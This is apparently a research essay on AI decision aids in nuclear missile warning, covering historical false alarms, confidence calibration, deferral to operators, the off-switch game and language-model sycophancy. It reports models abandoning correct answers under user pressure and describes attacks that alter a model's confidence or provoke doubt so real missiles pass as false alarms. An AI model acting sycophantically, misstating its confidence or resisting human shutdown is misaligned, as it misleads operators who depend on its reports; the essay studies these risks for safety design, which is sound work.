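| Faulty equipment, June 1980 | Unfamiliar input, since the numbers followed no pattern | Comparison of data sent with data received |
| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | High confidence | The satellite picture; the sun's position; a second satellite |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Confident, correctly, that a rocket was in flight | The launch notice; a longer track |

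The November 1979 false alarm is the hardest case for an aid that checks only its own output. The test data imitated the attack that American officers expected, so they would have matched an aid's training on simulated attacks more closely than anything the real sensors had ever produced. Every method that relies on the classifier would have increased the crew's confidence. A label identifying the data as a test would have ended the alarm at once, if it had stayed attached when the data reached the live display.

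In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system rated the reliability of its alert "highest". Calibrating that rating would have required comparing past alerts rated "highest" with actual launches, including some alerts issued when the sun's position could cause false readings. The system was new, so there were probably few alerts to compare.

But the sun's position is predictable, so a program could have made Forden and colleagues' calculation in advance and warned the crew that, for the next few minutes, reflected sunlight might look like a launch. That warning would have been much more useful than a lower reliability rating, because it would have told the crew what to look for in the satellite picture.

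### Graded alarms and live confidence

Research on showing operators a machine's uncertainty goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, who proposed graded alarms in 1988. These alarms have two or more levels, which show how likely the problem is to be real.

People who cannot check an alarm tend to respond about as often as alarms are true. In the first of four laboratory experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the proportion of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8 to 90 percent as the share of true alarms rose from 50 to 90 percent. When fewer than 40 percent of alarms were true, many more people ignored nearly all of them. Graded alarms should help by concentrating false alarms in the lower levels.

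A later experiment in Berlin compared different numbers of levels. Sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30 percent of batches were faulty, while doing a second task. They could not check the alarms.

| Alarm system | Share of alarms that were true, by level |
| --- | --- |
| One alarm, low threshold | 43 percent |
| One alarm, high threshold | 69 percent |
| Two levels | 29 and 88 percent |
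| Three levels | 18, 50 and 88 percent |

Students with three warning levels were better at separating real faults from false alarms than those with a single low-threshold alarm, while two levels brought no clear benefit. Most students with three levels simplified them, with ten of 14 ignoring nearly all the lowest warnings and at least half responding to nearly all the middle ones. The single alarm with a high threshold produced the best results. Its users missed the fewest faults, even though the system left more faults unflagged, because they believed the alarms they received.

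Copying that result in missile warning would be dangerous, because nobody can count the attacks that a higher threshold would miss. Grading alarms by the probability of attack would not work well in peacetime either. Even if the top level required evidence favouring an attack by another 100 to 1, its alarms would be true only about 9 percent of the time, far below the point at which participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments began to ignore alarms. Grading the evidence for a launch avoids this problem, because launches are common enough for top-level alarms to be right most of the time.

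Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe another remedy for the cry-wolf effect, which is to give operators information they can use to check the alarm themselves. Earlier research found that this works but takes time and attention away from other tasks.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is the classic test of a live confidence display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half also saw its current confidence, updated continuously. The second group stalled significantly less often and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This may matter most for missile warning,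 because a crew that has wrongly accepted or dismissed an alarm needs to notice in time to correct the mistake.

In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which describe the problem, with command displays, which show the pilot what to do. Both helped when accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. An aid that displays "heat signature resembles a missile" is therefore probably safer than one that displays "confirm attack".

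People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were right. The participants did this across 50 trials and found out after each one whether the AI had been right.

| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
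| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62 percent | 86 percent |
| Too high | 55 percent | 87 percent |
| Too low | 62 percent | 88 percent |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42 percent | 69 percent |

In the reversed condition, 44 percent of participants never learned the pattern. A missile crew would struggle to learn even a pattern of simple overconfidence, because seeing 50 serious alarms would take about 50 years and the crew would be told each time that the alarm was false. Without informative feedback, people may respond to confidence even when it is uninformative, as the West Point cadets did when a favourable description made them more open to wrong advice.

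### How well language models state their own confidence

A language model in a warning post might summarise data or answer an operator's questions, and the operator could ask it how likely its output is to be correct. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, lists false output presented confidently among the main risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

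The best models are now about as good as a careful person at stating their confidence on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Companies have since released stronger models, but these aren't necessarily better calibrated, as one of the newer models in the test had the worst score, 0.367.

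Models' estimates of their own success are much less accurate on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved geometry problems it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved only 10.3 percent. Letting the model pick its own problems probably widened the gap, because it would have tended to choose problems it had misjudged as easy. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70.

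Small models are worse at indicating when they may be wrong. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually give near-maximum confidence ratings whether their answers are right or wrong. This could matter for a warning post that had to run a model on its own isolated computers, which might only have capacity for a small one.

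Assessing a missile alarm is more like the unsolved problems than the multiple-choice questions, because the situation is new and nobody already knows the answer. A language model's estimates might help a crew decide which report to check first, but the crew should not pass them up the chain of command as probabilities.

### Constant doubt, deception and the missing flag

An aid that reports its uncertainty accurately may do it so often that crews stop reading the reports. In peacetime, the probability that an alarm means an attack is always tiny, so a display of it would show nearly the same figure every time. Warnings about data quality could become routine too. American posts held about twelve conferences a day in early 1980. If an aid flagged 5 percent of them, crews would see about four flags a week, nearly all of them harmless.

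An adversary could exploit the flags. The method in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) changed a model's confidence without changing its answer, so a user would have seen nothing odd. It required full access to the model's internals and a new calculation for each item, which would be hard to achieve against a classified system. But an attacker might not need access to the model, because jamming a sensor shortly before an attack could trigger a health warning and give the crew a reason to dismiss what followed.

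It may also be easier to make a model uncertain than to hide its uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small changes to images could raise a model's uncertainty more easily than they could make unfamiliar images look normal, although large enough changes did that too. This difference would help an attacker who wants real missiles to pass for a false alarm more than one who wants to provoke a launch, because the second attacker would need to hide the model's uncertainty.

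Designers can test an aid against known attacks, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that detectors able to withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work. Shaw and colleagues cite RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects that it will become easier to feed false data into an adversary's systems than to detect it.

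The least obvious danger comes when no flag appears. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 assessments and gets 100 wrong. It flags 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Only 20 of the 875 unflagged assessments are wrong, or 2.3 percent, so a crew could reasonably learn to treat an unflagged assessment as almost certainly right.

That lesson holds only for the kinds of error that the flag can detect. If a new kind of fault triggers the flag no more often than a correct assessment does, the absence of a flag is no evidence against that fault, yet the crew will feel as reassured as before. The serious American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mostly came from faults that nobody had planned for. The display could partly remedy this by listing the checks that the aid ran and those it could not run. A message such as "No fault found; origin of data not checked" would be more accurate than a green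 light, though less reassuring.

### A number, a category or a reason to check

A number is the most precise way to show doubt, and a commander can combine it with other evidence, but it does not necessarily change how much people trust the aid. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, recalibrating the forecasts made no apparent difference to participants' reported trust. People also tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. On the curve that Nizri and colleagues used, 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and 1 percent like almost 4 percent.

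Researchers tried adjusting the displayed probabilities to cancel out people's distortion of them, which brought decisions closer to the forecasts. This would be a bad idea in missile warning, because an aid that displayed 90 percent when its estimate was 79 percent would mislead every other post that combined the figure with its own data.

A category such as "low confidence" is quicker to read, and the Berlin students reduced finer gradations to something like two categories anyway. But such a category hides what the confidence refers to, as "high confidence" did at NORAD in 1979 and "highest" did in 1983.

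Naming the reason for doubt should avoid this, but experiments with explanations have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 percent, while the AI's confidence weakly predicted whether people switched.

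The most relevant comparison is in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and another read the reasons for its verdict.

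| | Certainty only | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted correct verdicts | 73 percent | 71 percent | 76 percent |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 36 percent | 32 percent | 39 percent |
| Documents opened | 83 percent | 55 percent | 57 percent |

The differences in acceptance were too small to be statistically significant, and some participants found the reasons for uncertainty confusing. The one clear effect of the explanations was that people opened fewer of the documents. So people can treat a stated reason as a substitute for checking, even when it is meant to encourage doubt.

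When a decision aid warns that it may be unreliable, it should give the reason along with a specific check. In November 1979, a useful message would have been "Display shows over 200 submarine missiles; coastal radars show none. Compare the direct radar feed." In 1983, it might have been "Sun nearly in line with satellite. Look for a launch trail in the picture." An operator could do either check in well under a minute and report the result up the chain of command even if it was inconclusive. When only three to seven minutes remain, the aid should also show how long a check will take, so the crew does not start one it cannot finish.

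No experiment has tested this combination on missile crews. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing nuclear decision aids with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, when they would be most likely to read the reason and skip the check. Those trials should include cases in which the aid labels an alarm false and then reports a reason to doubt that label. An aid that reported doubts only about its attack warnings would always push the crew toward dismissing them, and in peacetime it would always appear to be right.

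## Decision aids that yield to an operator's doubt

Sometimes the operator doubts an alarm when the aid reports no problem with it. The aid could then keep its estimate, lower it, prompt the operator for a reason, or stop giving an estimate and leave the assessment to the operator. The best response depends mostly on how much the operator's doubt reveals about the alarm.

### Doubt as evidence

An operator's doubt is evidence, just as a radar report is, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Its likelihood ratio is:

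P(doubt | alarm is false) / P(doubt | alarm is true)

Suppose an aid puts the probability of a real launch at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The operator doubts 80 percent of false alarms and 20 percent of real launches, so doubt is four times as likely when the alarm is false. If the operator doubts this alarm, the odds are divided by 4, which gives 0.375 to 1, or about 27 percent. If the operator accepts it, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent.

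An operator who doubts every alarm is as likely to doubt a real one as a false one, so the ratio is 1 and the aid's estimate should stay at 60 percent.

This ratio is the operator's score, *s* / *m*, from the override condition. As with calibration, engineers could estimate it for launches but not for attacks. An aid can therefore use an operator's doubt to adjust its estimate of whether a missile is in the air, but it has no comparable basis for adjusting an estimate of whether war has begun.

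The ratio also depends on the reason for the doubt. The figures in this table are invented, and the aid starts at 60 percent each time.

| Reason for doubt | Doubts false alarms | Doubts real launches | Ratio | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No launch trail in the direct sensor picture | 90 percent | 5 percent | 18 | 8 percent |
| Signal looks weak, but the aid has already used its strength | 60 percent | 50 percent | 1.2 | 56 percent |
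| Doubts every alarm | 100 percent | 100 percent | 1 | 60 percent |

An operator's check of the sensor picture counts for a lot if the aid never used that picture. But if the operator's doubt rests on a weak signal and the aid has already lowered its estimate for that reason, the doubt adds little, because lowering the estimate again would count the same evidence twice. A second operator's doubt can also repeat evidence already counted. Two independent doubts, each with a ratio of 4, would lower the estimate from 60 to 9 percent, but if the second operator is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at the 27 percent reached after the first doubt.

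The aid often lacks political context as well. An operator may know that Norway has announced a research rocket, which would explain a real object on the radar. Calm relations between governments make an attack less likely, but they hardly affect whether a missile is in the air. The operator should report calm relations as a separate reason, and nobody should count them again if the designers have already built a peacetime base rate into the aid.

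The aid should ask for the reason behind an operator's doubt before it changes its estimate. It could offer a few choices, such as "nothing in sensor picture", "other sensor disagrees", "looks like test data" and "attack seems unlikely", and the operator could pick one in a few seconds. Until the operator answers, the aid should hold its estimate and mark it as disputed. The question must not delay the operator's report, especially when only a few minutes remain.

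If a decision aid stops giving its assessment when the operator disagrees with it, the operator loses a second opinion, although silence seems more respectful of the operator. Staff at other command posts might also take the silence for agreement.

### Learning to defer

In research on "learning to defer", developers train a program to hand some cases to a person, usually before that person has given an opinion. The idea grew out of rejection learning, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is unsure and incurs a fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that somebody still has to decide the rejected cases, and that person may do worse than the program. In their example, a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at it.

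Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method for a simple rule. The program defers when:

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(program's best answer is right | case)

They added "defer" to the program's list of possible answers and trained it to minimise this loss on past cases:

−log p(correct answer) − *r* × log p(defer)

Here *p* is the probability the program gives to an option, and *r* is 1 if the person was right in that case and 0 if not. The first term rewards the correct answer in every case, and the second rewards deferring only in cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the rule above, given enough data and a flexible enough program.

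Under this rule, an aid that estimates a 60 percent chance of a launch should defer to an operator who is right 80 percent of the time, while an aid that estimates a 90 percent chance should not. But the operator's doubt would still matter in the second case: with a ratio of 4, it should lower the estimate from 90 to 69 percent. A deferring system does not make this adjustment, because it outputs either the program's answer or the operator's without combining them.

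Training on past alarms would also fail, because all of them were false. If the operator and the program both dismissed every alarm, the two sides of the rule would be equal, and ties go to the operator. The system would then hand every alarm to an operator who might never recognise an attack. This method, too, is usable only for identifying launches.

Even for launches, Mozannar and Sontag's method could weaken the overlapping checks that a nuclear warning system needs. They train the program to concentrate on cases the person gets wrong, which makes the pair more accurate when the program has limited capacity. If operators easily recognise sunlight on clouds, the program could neglect that problem and concentrate on space debris. It would then be a poor check on an operator who misjudged the sunlight.

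Human reliability also changes during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. Their program adjusts for such changes by tracking whether the person's recent answers were right. In use, that record covers only cases that the program handed to the person and somebody later verified. Serious missile alarms are so rare that the program would have almost nothing to track.

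Other recent work addresses practical problems in handing cases to people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assigns a higher penalty to deferral when human reviewers are busy, which would matter if several alarms arrived at once. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) have the program learn both which expert should take a case and what information that expert should receive. Choosing the information looks more useful for missile warning, since an aid could send the operator the sensor picture most likely to show whether an alarm is real.

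### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of when a machine does better by letting a person stop it and when it does not. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

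Suppose warning software can send an alarm to other command posts automatically, as the Soviet system apparently did in 1983, or show it to an operator first. There is a 60 percent chance that the launch is real. Sending the alarm is worth +10 if the launch is real and −10 if the alarm is false, so sending it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Switching the software off is worth 0. If the operator blocks every false alarm and no real one, showing it to the operator first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6.

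Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, meaning that the human stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the action could do good or harm given the robot's information, because the human's decision then adds to that information.

Real operators make mistakes, and the value of waiting falls accordingly.

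| Operator | Blocks false alarms | Blocks real ones | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100 percent | 0 percent | 6 |
| Ratio of 4 | 80 percent | 20 percent | 4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 percent | 50 percent | 1 |
| Blocks everything | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0 |

Sending the alarm at once is worth 2, so waiting is better only for the first two operators. The break-even ratio is 1.5, the same as the odds that the launch is real. This matches the override condition when both mistakes are equally harmful.

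The paper's model also allows for human mistakes, but assumes they become rarer as more is at stake. That seems optimistic for a crew with four minutes left. An extreme case of an unreliable operator is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the model, the human is also the only source of further information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In missile warning, a second radar may be about to report, and waiting for it could be more useful than asking the operator.

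The result also depends on the machine being uncertain enough. A program with complete confidence in its answer gains nothing by waiting for a human, even one who never errs, and does worse by waiting for one who can. Given the realistic test data of November 1979, software following this logic would probably not have waited, just when the crew's doubt was most valuable. Designers should therefore build the wait into the system rather than let the software calculate whether to wait.

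*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine can still always defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. At a warning post, neither the operator nor the software knows everything. In such cases, giving the human more information can sometimes make the machine defer less, so better displays for the operator would not guarantee that the software defers more often.

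### Language models that give way too easily

A language model that summarises the data or answers an operator's questions might change its output because the operator objects, unlike the rule-based programs that now detect launches. In several recent experiments, models abandoned correct answers when users disagreed, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models about the latitudes of cities, then gave them advice supposedly from a second model whose accuracy was stated. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule justified when the advice contradicted its answer, and by about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. A warning aid with this flaw would give an operator's doubt much more weight than their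 agreement.

Arguments can be very effective at changing a model's answer even without social pressure. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, showed seven models a plausible argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their correct answers, depending on the model, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4 percent. The models ran with reasoning modes off, which may have made them easier to persuade.

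An objection can also lead a model to correct a mistake, so the rate of abandoned answers measures only part of the objection's effect. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results for one of them, Qwen3-4B, depended on how much it could write before answering again.

| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
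| Correct answers abandoned | 8.4 percent | 13.6 percent |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3 percent | 43.2 percent |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

Lee shows that such a challenge raises accuracy only if accuracy was below *c* / (*c* + *k*) beforehand, where *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* is the share of correct answers that it abandons. For the longer replies this limit is about 76 percent, and the model started at 66 percent. An empty "Are you sure?" can do more harm when the aid is more accurate. With the same *c* and *k*, an aid that was right 95 percent of the time would lose almost 11 percentage points.

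Other results for small models are less encouraging. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned about 42 percent of their correct answers under pressure and corrected only 12 to 14 percent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges overturned correct answers without correcting wrong ones. Size may explain part of the difference, since *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found the two rates about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lee's model did better than that with only 4 billion parameters, so its room to reason probably mattered too.

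Among larger models, behaviour varies widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the calculation when a user objected, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new work, and when users stated the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A single "flip rate" would not distinguish between these behaviours.

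Huang and Zhang also found that, on moral questions, the models that moved most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not generally the ones that moved most when a user merely disputed the answer. Testing a model with one kind of objection would therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to the other. Opposing opinions moved answers about 40 percentage points more on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those where they always agreed. A model's answers would be similarly divided on an ambiguous missile alarm.

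If an aid changed its assessment whenever the operator objected, its agreement with the operator would be worthless as evidence. But a commander told that both had classified an alarm as false might take this as two independent assessments. Such an aid would appear to work very well in peacetime, but during a crisis a frightened operator could get it to confirm a false alarm as real.

Making the model less responsive to suggestions is not a good solution. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the source of the suggestion was described as reliable, the rates were only 27 percent for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was missing useful corrections. A decision aid that responded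 as little to suggestions might ignore an operator who had just checked the radar.

Training has a similar side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to resist users who objected without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points, but also its justified corrections by about 50 points. Training the models to accept justified corrections as well helped, though not reliably.

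It would be safer for the language model only to match the operator's words to one of the listed reasons, ask the operator to confirm the choice, and pass it to a simple program that applies a fixed likelihood ratio. The program should also check the reason where it can. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the result itself, so a mistaken report that "radar shows nothing" could sway a model nearly as much as the actual radar result.

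### Aids that question the operator

Maggetti (2026) argues in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that an aid should be able to distrust its operator, meaning that it should give less weight to unreliable human input. Maggetti supports this with two imagined histories. In one, a fully autonomous AI replaces Petrov, trusts the satellite data and starts a retaliatory launch. In the other, an AI at Chernobyl correctly warns that the reactor is unsafe, but the operators silence it because it can only advise.

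Maggetti concludes that authority should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A reactor's safety system should be able to overrule people, because failing to shut down is worse than shutting down needlessly. In nuclear warning, a false alarm could start a war, so people should have the final say.

The conclusion about nuclear warning is sensible, but the Petrov story supports it only weakly. The story assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning, which Podvig disputes, and that Petrov broke procedure, which he probably did not. Maggetti checked whether both stories were plausible by asking three chatbots one-line questions, which is hardly an independent test. The comparison also omits the case where an operator dismisses a real attack. Keeping the final decision with a person does not solve that problem, and an aid that never signals disagreement would make it worse.

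An aid needs much less authority to question an operator than to overrule one. At Pearl Harbor, an aid could have displayed a message to Lieutenant Tyler, "Echo suggests more than 50 aircraft. How many bombers are due?" Tyler would still have made the decision, but he would have had to consider the best evidence against it.

The aid should show the same question to an operator who confirms an alarm without opening the sensor picture as to one who rejects it without looking. If the question appeared only after rejections, it would push crews towards believing alarms, and in peacetime almost all of those rejections would be correct.

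The aid also has to object clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models often hide disagreement behind agreeable phrasing, and a study with 300 people linked the wording of an objection to how well it corrected their beliefs. A tired operator could easily miss an objection that begins with praise. Fixed wording such as "Aid disagrees: two radars are tracking an object" would be safer. The aid should give this message once and then let the operator work.

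### Two estimates or one

After the exchange, the system can merge the operator's doubt into the aid's estimate or show the two separately. A merged figure is quick to read, and it makes full use of both if the likelihood ratio is right. But it doesn't show how the disagreement arose. An estimate of 27 percent could come from an aid at 60 percent and an operator with a vague doubt, or from an aid at 90 percent and a sensor check with a likelihood ratio of 24. A commander might want to investigate the second case much more urgently.

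Merging also makes it easy to count the operator's doubt twice. Suppose a post sends out the merged 27 percent with a note that the operator doubts the alarm. If another post treats the doubt as new evidence, it will divide the odds by 4 again and arrive at 9 percent.

Separate records also help engineers improve the merging over time. To estimate an operator's likelihood ratio, engineers need to know what the aid estimated before the operator spoke, what the operator said and why, and what the object turned out to be. Overwriting the first estimate destroys data they need. In Maggetti's Chernobyl story, the AI's surviving log is the only reason investigators learn that its warnings were correct.

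The first estimate should be stored outside any language model's conversation so that it remains available for comparison. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it could not. Seeing the first answer made the model more likely to keep it, and hiding that answer made the model more likely to give criticism too much weight. A second assessment written by a model could therefore stay too close to the first or move too far from it.

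For a warning post, the best display would show the aid's first estimate, the operator's assessment and the reason for it. Beneath these, it could show the combined probability and the likelihood ratio used, so that another post could recalculate it. The display might read, "Aid: launch 60 percent. Operator: probably false, no trail in sensor picture. Combined: 8 percent, ratio 18." This takes a few seconds to read, and if the operator is wrong, the aid's original warning remains for someone else to act on.

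## Procedures that permit departure, and the case against them

After entering a doubt on the display, an operator must still carry out, delay or skip the next step that procedure requires. Software could support that choice in several ways, some of which take much more power away from the people who wrote the rules.

### What an aid could offer

The table runs from the weakest support to the strongest.

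| What the aid does | Who holds authority | What the log should contain | How someone could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the options that procedure already allows | The operator, within existing rules | Options shown, option chosen, time | A designer or intruder leaves out an option |
| Attaches the operator's dissent to the report | The operator writes it; the commander decides what to do about it | Both estimates and the reason for the dissent | Operators dissent every time to protect themselves |
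| Triggers a pre-authorised hold on a named step | The operator starts it; the commander can end it | Step held, reason, check under way, start and end times | An attacker provokes doubt; a disloyal operator stalls |
| Advises skipping a required step | The operator on paper, the aid's designers in practice | All of the above, plus the software version and its input data | An intruder alters the software to suppress a true warning |

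An aid that lists an operator's options can include only those in the rules. In June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer apparently had no way to close an alarm on the grounds that the data were untrustworthy. An aid could not have added that option, though it might have shown the people who wrote the rules that the option was missing.

Attaching a dissent is usually within the rules and takes almost no time, and the original warning still goes up the chain. But operators have to dissent selectively, because a commander learns nothing from a dissent attached to every alarm.

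A hold would delay one step for a short, fixed time while the operator ran a check. The report would still go up the chain of command as usual. The rule NORAD adopted after the June 1980 alarms was in effect a standing hold, since it kept the Strategic Air Command from raising its posture until better evidence came in. A hold under the operator's control would start when the operator had doubts and end when the fixed time ran out.

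Letting an aid advise an operator to skip a step is much harder to defend. Its advice would always look right in peacetime. An operator with two minutes left might simply follow it, and if the attack was real, the operator and the designers could each blame the other.

Software can drift from one of these roles into another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, includes preventing "function creep" into sensitive decisions among its policy options. An aid that lists options would be close to giving advice if an update made it rank them.

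### The case for strict procedure

Commanders need to know what it means when they receive no report. If operators must report every alarm, it means that there was no alarm, but if they may withhold reports, it could also mean that somebody rejected one. Crews change with every shift, and each would apply a slightly different standard for rejecting alarms.

Strict rules also guard against unauthorised acts. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear weapons must never go off without authorisation and must always work when authorised. Giving warning operators discretion threatens the second requirement, because a disloyal operator could stall a true warning and pass the delay off as a permitted hold. Under strict rules, a missing report would be an immediate sign that something was wrong.

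An enemy could also exploit known hesitation. Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 alarm have been public for decades. An attacker who had read his interviews could open with five missiles, or wait until the sun lined up with a satellite. Published rules on when a crew may hold would help such an attacker even more.

Another argument is that automatic responses make nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare a nuclear confrontation to a game of chicken, which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who expects devastating retaliation has good reason not to carry out a nuclear threat, but the prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer unless somebody had programmed it to weigh the consequences.

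They tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin makes the final decision to launch. In the other, AI launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In the two public studies, each participant read one version, while the British Members of Parliament (MPs) read both.

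| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thought Russia more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39 percent in both versions |
| Less willing to defy it | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Thought accidental nuclear use more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

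The MPs' answers fit the theory poorly. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), opens with the broader claim that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That overstates the results for the MPs, who most resemble the people such a threat would target.

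The experiment also varied who decides to launch, not how much discretion a warning crew has. And the threat it tested was to start a nuclear war over a conventional battle, which is hard to believe, so automation makes it much more credible. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already easier to believe. An operator's discretion weakens deterrence only if an attacker expects it to prevent that retaliation, and it would be reckless to count on that against a country with submarines at sea. The risk to deterrence is more serious for a country whose weapons might not survive the first strike.

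A launch system connected directly to warning sensors would also be extremely dangerous. If serious false alarms happen once a year on average, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is about 8 percent, or 1 − *e*^(−30/365). If crises made false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 56 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings are no reason to build such systems. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, as they describe it, left the launch to an officer in a bunker.

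So the credibility argument is weak when applied to operators. The arguments about silence, disloyalty and exploitation are stronger, especially against withholding reports.

### Faults that rule-writers did not foresee

Rules written after a fault tend to address only that fault. Test data again reached crews as real in March 1980, despite the rules adopted after November 1979. No checklist had an entry for a line test that turned zeros into 2s, or for sunlight on high clouds over Montana.

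AI could make faults harder to foresee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that past safety reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately. Both assumptions may fail for AI. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. Whoever writes the procedures for using an AI aid has to do so despite both gaps.

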